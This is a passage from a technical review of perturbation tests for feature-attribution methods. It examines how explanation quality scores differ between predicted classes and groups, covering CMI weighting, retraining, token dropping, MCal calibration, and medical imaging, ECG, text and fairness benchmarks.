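If the signs differ, CMI is 0. A method that consistently ranks features backwards can therefore have a high CMI.

The harmonic mean is low when either part is low, which is meant to catch strategies that produce tiny positive scores on most instances. It doesn't reliably catch a flat class, as this example with two equally large classes shows.

| DDS in class 0 | DDS in class 1 | Mean DDS | PES | CMI |
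|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.20 | All 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| All 0.001 | All 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Half just above 0, half just below | All 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

In the second row, nearly all of the size comes from class 1, and the consistency comes from both classes. The index is the same as for a method that works equally well on both classes.

Šimić and colleagues rank attribution methods under each strategy and average the ranks, weighting each strategy by the square of its highest CMI. In their example, the best method has a CMI of 0.0491 with uniform noise and 0.4506 with the sample mean, so the second ranking counts about 84 times as much. This weighting largely avoids the problem with AMEE's equal weights, but a strategy can also get a high weight by working very well on one class. Suppose strategy A produces a DDS of 0.60 throughout class 1 and scores scattered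 closely around zero in class 0, while strategy B produces 0.15 throughout both. Their CMIs are 0.375 and 0.261, so A gets about twice B's weight.

#### What the index showed

Šimić and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods, including a random one, with five network designs on FordA, FordB, Wafer and two datasets of fetal heart recordings. They trained 30 networks for each combination of design and dataset and examined the five best. As a check, they computed CMI for an untrained ResNet on FordA. The highest CMI was 0.006, compared with 0.451 for a trained ResNet.

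Three perturbation strategies did best on average over all datasets and designs: replacing values with zero, replacing them with the mean of the series, and applying a Laplace filter, which keeps only abrupt changes. Smoothing strategies did worst. Wafer was an exception, because strategies that alter the input drastically worked best there. Feature ablation, a form of occlusion, was generally the best attribution method, and KernelSHAP and LIME did poorly.

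CMI is normally computed once for a whole dataset, and the rankings of methods use that dataset-wide value. In one analysis, Šimić and colleagues calculated it separately for the two classes of FordA, using five ResNets. The strategies had different CMI values in the two classes and ranked differently. Šimić and colleagues attribute the difference in values to the number of time points the network needs, which is smaller for engines with a symptom than for engines without one.

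That comparison supports choosing strategies by class, but it doesn't show that this closes the gap. Since every instance already has a DDS, calculating CMI and the weights by class would take almost no extra computation. Most of the method's computation goes into running several strategies. With regions of 2.5% and a stopping point of 50%, each strategy takes 40 model runs per instance and attribution method.

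### Retraining and dropping patches

Changing the model can reduce missingness bias. Jain and colleagues retrained image classifiers with a random half of the patches removed from every training image. For ResNet-50, one training run took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often when the researchers blacked out patches. The test of LIME explanations also began to separate the four rankings, which had been indistinguishable on the original ResNet, and the network's own explanations did best.

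A vision transformer allows a solution that needs less computation. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which also records the patch's position, and it can process an incomplete set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out and largely avoid the bias. Retraining the transformer on incomplete images made little difference to the test.

Dropping tokens needs no replacement value, so no replacement colour can act as evidence for a class, but the remaining patches may still lead a model to a default class. The method doesn't carry over to ResNet or InceptionTime, whose filters need a value at every position. Built-in support for missing values doesn't always help either. Sridhar and colleagues report that using this feature of XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, increased the bias on two medical datasets.

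### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the model computes for an altered input and applies a linear correction:

R(z) = Wz + b

For m classes, W is a table of m × m numbers and b is a list of m numbers, so a two-class model needs only six. MCal chooses them to minimise the average of

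−ln p̂(c)

where c is the class the model predicted for the original input and p̂(c) is the corrected probability of that class for the altered input. The correction thus learns to restore the original prediction and needs no labels. The objective is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum worse than the best one. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of removed features.

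They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- images: brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, with a vision transformer
- text: two sets of medical exam questions, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B
- tables: PhysioNet, breast cancer and fetal heart monitoring data, with XGBoost

MCal consistently reduced the shift in overall predictions and often did better than retraining. Retraining did better on the brain scans, where it lowered the divergence between the original and altered predictions to 0.0007, but it still left a divergence of 0.15 to 0.17 on the exam questions. MCal's correction did not reduce accuracy. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also better preserved the prediction on their own after the correction.

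#### What a correction could do for a flat class

An invented example shows how MCal could affect DS. At one step of a test, the LeRF copy has a 0.99 probability of being class 0 (log-odds 4.60) and the MoRF copy has 0.97 (log-odds 3.48). If the correction subtracts 3.48 from both log-odds, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.50, and the difference between the curves grows from 0.02 to 0.25.

Moving the probabilities away from 1 makes the evidence visible without changing it. If the two copies had the same logits, they would still have the same probability after the correction. MCal could therefore reveal weak evidence for a class, but it can't add evidence that the model doesn't use. Sridhar and colleagues didn't measure DS, so we don't know whether this happens in practice.

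### Whether it is still the same model

The main objection to changing the model is that the explanations are supposed to describe the original. Šimić and colleagues consider retraining unrealistic for someone who wants to choose an attribution method for a model that already exists. The objection holds even if the changed model has similar accuracy, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. When Jain and colleagues tested a vision transformer, explanations from a second transformer of the same design, trained from different random starting values, did worse than the model's own.

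The objection no longer applies if the retrained model replaces the original in use, because the retrained model is then the one that needs explaining. This is a sensible option for a system still in development. Dropping tokens avoids retraining, and Jain and colleagues stress that they could evaluate explanations directly on the original transformer. An image with missing tokens is still an unusual input for a model trained on complete images, but their results suggest that the transformer handles such images well.

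MCal is somewhere in between. Sridhar and colleagues write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend people to use the corrected version. A researcher could instead apply the correction only to altered inputs, leaving the prediction being explained unchanged. But the perturbation curves would then describe the model together with its correction, and a high score might partly depend on it. Reporting class scores with and without the correction would show readers how much it matters. For a retrained model, it would be useful to compare its attributions on unaltered inputs with the original model's.

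### Evidence on class gaps

None of the studies of these methods compared class gaps in attribution scores before and after applying them. Retraining, token dropping and MCal have reduced the overall shift in predictions, but that does not show that they reduce class gaps. The only evidence of smaller gaps comes from averaging the class scores published by Baer and colleagues, and this narrowed the gaps in only some cases.

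| Change | Cause it could address | Extra cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging strategies | Replacement values that favour different classes | One full test per strategy | Smaller gaps on some artificial data |
| Choosing a strategy per instance | A replacement value that favours the explained class | One model run per candidate and instance | None measured |
| Prototype-based noise | Noise unsuited to the class | Computing the prototypes | Clearer differences between explanation methods |
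| AMEE | Dependence on one strategy or classifier | A test for every pair of strategy and classifier | Rankings closer to the known features |
| Weighting by CMI | Unsuitable strategies | One full test per strategy | Random rankings correctly placed last |
| Retraining | Unfamiliar replacement values | Training the model again | Fewer changed predictions |
| Dropping tokens | Replacement values that act as evidence | Very little, but needs a transformer | Less prediction shift |
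| MCal | A shift toward certain classes | Fitting a small linear correction | Less prediction shift |

None of these changes deals directly with redundant evidence, for which continuing the test past the halfway point is more promising.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could test each change on a model with a known flat class and report DS and the available drop for every class, along with the scores of a random ranking. A change would have worked if the flat class's score rose for good attributions but stayed at zero for random ones. Even then, a gap between classes might remain, because Baer and colleagues also found class differences in location scores.

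## Evidence from images, medical data and text

Most of the evidence for class gaps so far comes from time series. For other data, researchers have published a few perturbation scores by class, more location scores by class, and some scores that compare groups of people. Only the perturbation scores directly test whether the time-series finding holds for other data. Tomsett and colleagues published the earliest of these, for CIFAR-10 photographs, and all of their scores depended on the class. A much more recent set comes from brain scans.

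### Perturbation scores for three brain tumours

Akter et al. trained a ResNet-50 to classify 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients as meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which takes the patterns a late layer of the network detects and weights them by their influence on the explained class. They repeated the experiment five times, each time testing on patients left out of the training data. The table shows their average scores and adds the difference between insertion and deletion.

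| Tumour | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Glioma | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Pituitary | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| All scans | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The deletion and insertion scores rank the tumour types in opposite orders, with explanations for pituitary tumours best by deletion and those for meningiomas best by insertion. This is probably because the predicted probability of "pituitary" falls easily whichever pixels are missing, while that of "meningioma" stays high. The frog photographs in CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern as the pituitary tumours, with good MoRF and poor LeRF scores.

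Subtracting one score from the other removes most of this effect. The tumours differ by up to 0.62 in deletion and 0.53 in insertion, but by only 0.15 in the last column. That column equals DS only if both tests used the same replacement value, so it may only approximate DS. The difference of 0.15 is uncertain because the deletion and insertion scores varied between the five repeats, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.13.

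None of the three tumours has a flat score. Meningioma comes closest, and its deletion score of 0.69 would make sense if the network labels most of the badly damaged scans "meningioma". Running the network on a fully replaced scan would show whether meningioma is its default class.

Akter et al. also trained a second version of the network, rewarding it when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matched the flipped or cropped map of the original. The average insertion score rose from 0.73 to 0.78. Nearly all of the improvement came from gliomas, whose score rose from 0.81 to 0.92. The score for pituitary tumours barely changed, and the score for meningiomas fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

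Another score, computed by removing whole regions of the scan in order of their attribution, averaged 0.57 for both versions. However, it improved from 0.44 to 0.53 for meningiomas and declined from 0.42 to 0.39 for gliomas. These changes are small compared with the variation between repeats, so they may be noise, but even if they were real, the averages would not show them.

### Electrocardiograms

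The largest recent study of electrocardiograms, which are also time series, used far more data than the experiments on engines and chip manufacturing. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on networks trained with a collection of 873,710 recordings. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and each network predicted only whether its diagnosis was present.

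Their perturbation test replaced data points 1% at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until 30% had been replaced. The new values were interpolated from neighbouring points, with a little noise added. After each step, they measured the networks' AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random recording with the diagnosis higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the original recordings, the average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

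| Attribution method | Approximate AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, Gradient × Input, plain gradients | 0.65 |
| Most other methods | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The main text gives these results only as averages for each method, so a method's lead could come from a few of the nine diagnoses. Even separate results for each diagnosis would not be per-class scores, because AUROC compares recordings with the diagnosis to recordings without it. Suppose a network gives every recording with the diagnosis a score of 0.9 and every other recording a score of 0.1. The AUROC falls to 0.5 whether the perturbation lowers the first group's scores to 0.1 or raises the second group's scores to 0.9.

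The main text reports one result by diagnosis, the correlation between a method's attributions for networks trained from different random starting values. Averaged over the 12 methods, this correlation ranged from 0.54 for low voltage and for an enlarged left ventricle to 0.62 for delayed conduction between the heart's chambers. The methods differed much more, from 0.29 for a variant of Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. The small differences between diagnoses are weak evidence against class gaps in perturbation scores, because attributions can agree across networks and still get a low score.

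### Image and text benchmarks

Other recent benchmarks contain the data for a per-class analysis but don't report one. Kavak and Wachinger tested 40 photographs of each of 37 cat and dog breeds, but their main results are averages by dataset and network. If the scores within a breed had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of that breed's average would be about 0.03, which is small enough to find a breed with a score near zero when the overall average is 0.30.

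Huang and Chan tested attribution methods for two language models on five text datasets. Three were classification datasets: two collections of film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. They report scores for whole datasets, not separately for positive and negative reviews.

Their results do have a similar problem across datasets. One of their measures blanks out words at random, choosing those with high attribution scores more often, and divides the resulting change in the model's output by the change from blanking out every word. They adjust the attribution scores so that every method blanks out the same share of words on average. With one of the language models, the scores were between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ but between 0.29 and 0.81 on the other four datasets, so BoolQ dominates the average.

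| Attribution method | Average over five datasets | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |

When BoolQ is left out of the average, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth of nine methods. Value Zeroing, which measures a word's influence by setting part of its internal representation to zero, rises from eighth to first. With BoolQ included, Value Zeroing does worse on average than random scores.

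The division probably explains why one dataset counts for so much. If blanking out every word changes the output by 0.80 and blanking out only the important words changes it by 0.40, the score is 0.50. If the two changes are 0.02 and 0.04, the score is 2. A default class, whose output changes little when the text is removed, could therefore get very high scores instead of flat ones. A per-class analysis of text would also have to report the denominator, just as an analysis of DS should report the available drop.

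### Location scores on chest X-rays

Location scores by class are easier to find in medicine, where radiologists can outline what a network is supposed to detect. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on 668 test X-rays and ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same findings independently to show how well experts agree.

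Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, but results for individual findings ranged from 76.2% lower for lung lesions to 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The network classified support devices such as tubes and pacemakers well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline in only 35.7% of cases.

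Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, later found a similar spread on the same X-rays with a newer network. They also built a network that classifies 64 patches of an X-ray separately and averages the results, so each patch's contribution is known. They made one set of maps from the raw patch scores and another from the patch scores multiplied by the predicted probability. The table gives the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point is inside the outline.

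| Finding | Grad-CAM | Raw patch scores | Scaled patch scores | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.769 |
| Consolidation | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Lung opacity | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.870 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.957 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.972 |
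| Fluid around the lung | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Support devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.195 | 0.794 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.814 |

The two kinds of patch map have almost the same average, but the raw scores do better by at least 0.25 on three findings and the scaled scores do better on the other seven. Some of the hit rates are very uncertain. Grad-CAM's 95% interval for pneumothorax runs from 0 to 0.50, because few of the X-rays show one. The difference between edema (0.55 to 0.75) and support devices (0.22 to 0.32) is much more reliable.

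#### What the location scores leave open

Part of the spread comes from the shape of the findings. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better on large findings and worse on long or irregular ones. They enlarged its maps from only 14 by 14 cells to the size of the X-ray, so a thin tube was hard to trace. A large outline is also easier to hit by chance, and the hit rate does not correct for this, unlike the location score for the artificial time series.

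As with the planted features, a low location score can also be caused by the network, and Saporta and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether the network or a bad attribution method is responsible. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects fractures from the letter "R" printed on the X-ray. A method that correctly highlights the letter would never hit the fracture, while one that highlights random bones sometimes would. In one of their own X-rays, the network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four attribution methods they compared highlighted a chest tube.

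Location and perturbation scores can diverge widely, as they did for the brain scans. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour for 25.0% of gliomas but only 7.1% of pituitary tumours. Yet pituitary tumours had by far the best deletion score, and the network recognised 94.9% of them. Akter et al. cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. The network may therefore recognise pituitary tumours partly from the surrounding anatomy.

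These benchmarks also leave out the class most likely to be a default. Saporta and colleagues excluded X-rays labelled "no finding" because there was nothing to outline. Location scores can show that some diseases have better maps than others, but they can't be calculated for a healthy class.

### Explanation quality for groups of people

Fairness studies group people by sex or race instead of by predicted class. Balagopalan and colleagues explained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. LIME and SHAP approximated each model around one person at a time, while a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, approximated it for everyone at once. The table shows how often LIME's approximation matched the neural network's predictions, averaged over five repeats.

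| Prediction | Groups | Mean gap between groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 20.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 points | 21.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |

The group with the worst explanations is not always the smallest. With two groups, its shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. For income, 6.9 / 20.6 is about one-third, so the group with the worse explanations made up about two-thirds of the people.

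The gaps depended heavily on the model and the method. For logistic regression, LIME's mean gaps were only 0.3 to 2.4 points, probably because LIME's linear imitations suit a linear model. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but it did when limited to fewer. Training LIME's imitations with more weight on the examples they got wrong narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups when training the decision trees mostly didn't help.

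Information about group membership seems to be one cause of the shortfalls and gaps in agreement. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the intensive-care data to ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex, both measures shrank to between 0 and 0.6 points for the tree and the additive model.

Balagopalan and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues (2022), who found that explanation quality can differ between subgroups when measured through the features an explanation uses. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal attributions are necessary for fairness but not sufficient, because groups may still differ in how well they can understand and act on an explanation. They also argue that, without causal assumptions, nobody can use observational data to establish whether explanations are fair.

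#### What group gaps share with class gaps

Researchers can compare average explanation scores between predicted classes or between groups of people, and in both cases a large category can hide a small one in the overall average. But a group of people usually contains several predicted classes, so a gap between classes can create a gap between groups. Suppose explanations score 0 for rejected loan applications and 0.40 for approved ones, regardless of the applicant's group. If the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the group averages are 0.32 and 0.08, although the explanations are equally good for both groups within each class. Averaging the scores separately for each combination of group and class would reveal this.

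The measurements differ too. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the imitation with the model on people's real, unaltered data, so replacement values can't have caused the gaps they found, and their results are not evidence that perturbation tests favour certain classes.

### How far the time-series finding has been reproduced

Perturbation scores also depend on the class in images, both for the CIFAR-10 photographs and for the brain scans. In the Ford recordings, one class stayed near zero under every attribution method and the other accounted for almost all of the average. The brain scans do not reproduce this more specific result, and they were tested with only one attribution method and one network design.

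Flat classes are still plausible outside time series, because their likely causes also occur there. Predictions for blacked-out ImageNet photographs drift toward a few classes, some graph classifiers have a default class, and removing features shifted the predictions of medical models for images, text and tables. None of these experiments measured DS by class.

Applying the result to electrocardiograms takes a fairly small extrapolation, because a network that looks for one diagnosis can easily treat "absent" as its default. Arends and colleagues could check this by plotting the predicted probabilities separately for recordings with and without the diagnosis. Text requires a larger extrapolation. Huang and Chan alter the words' internal representations and divide by the effect of removing everything, so even the direction of a class gap is hard to predict.
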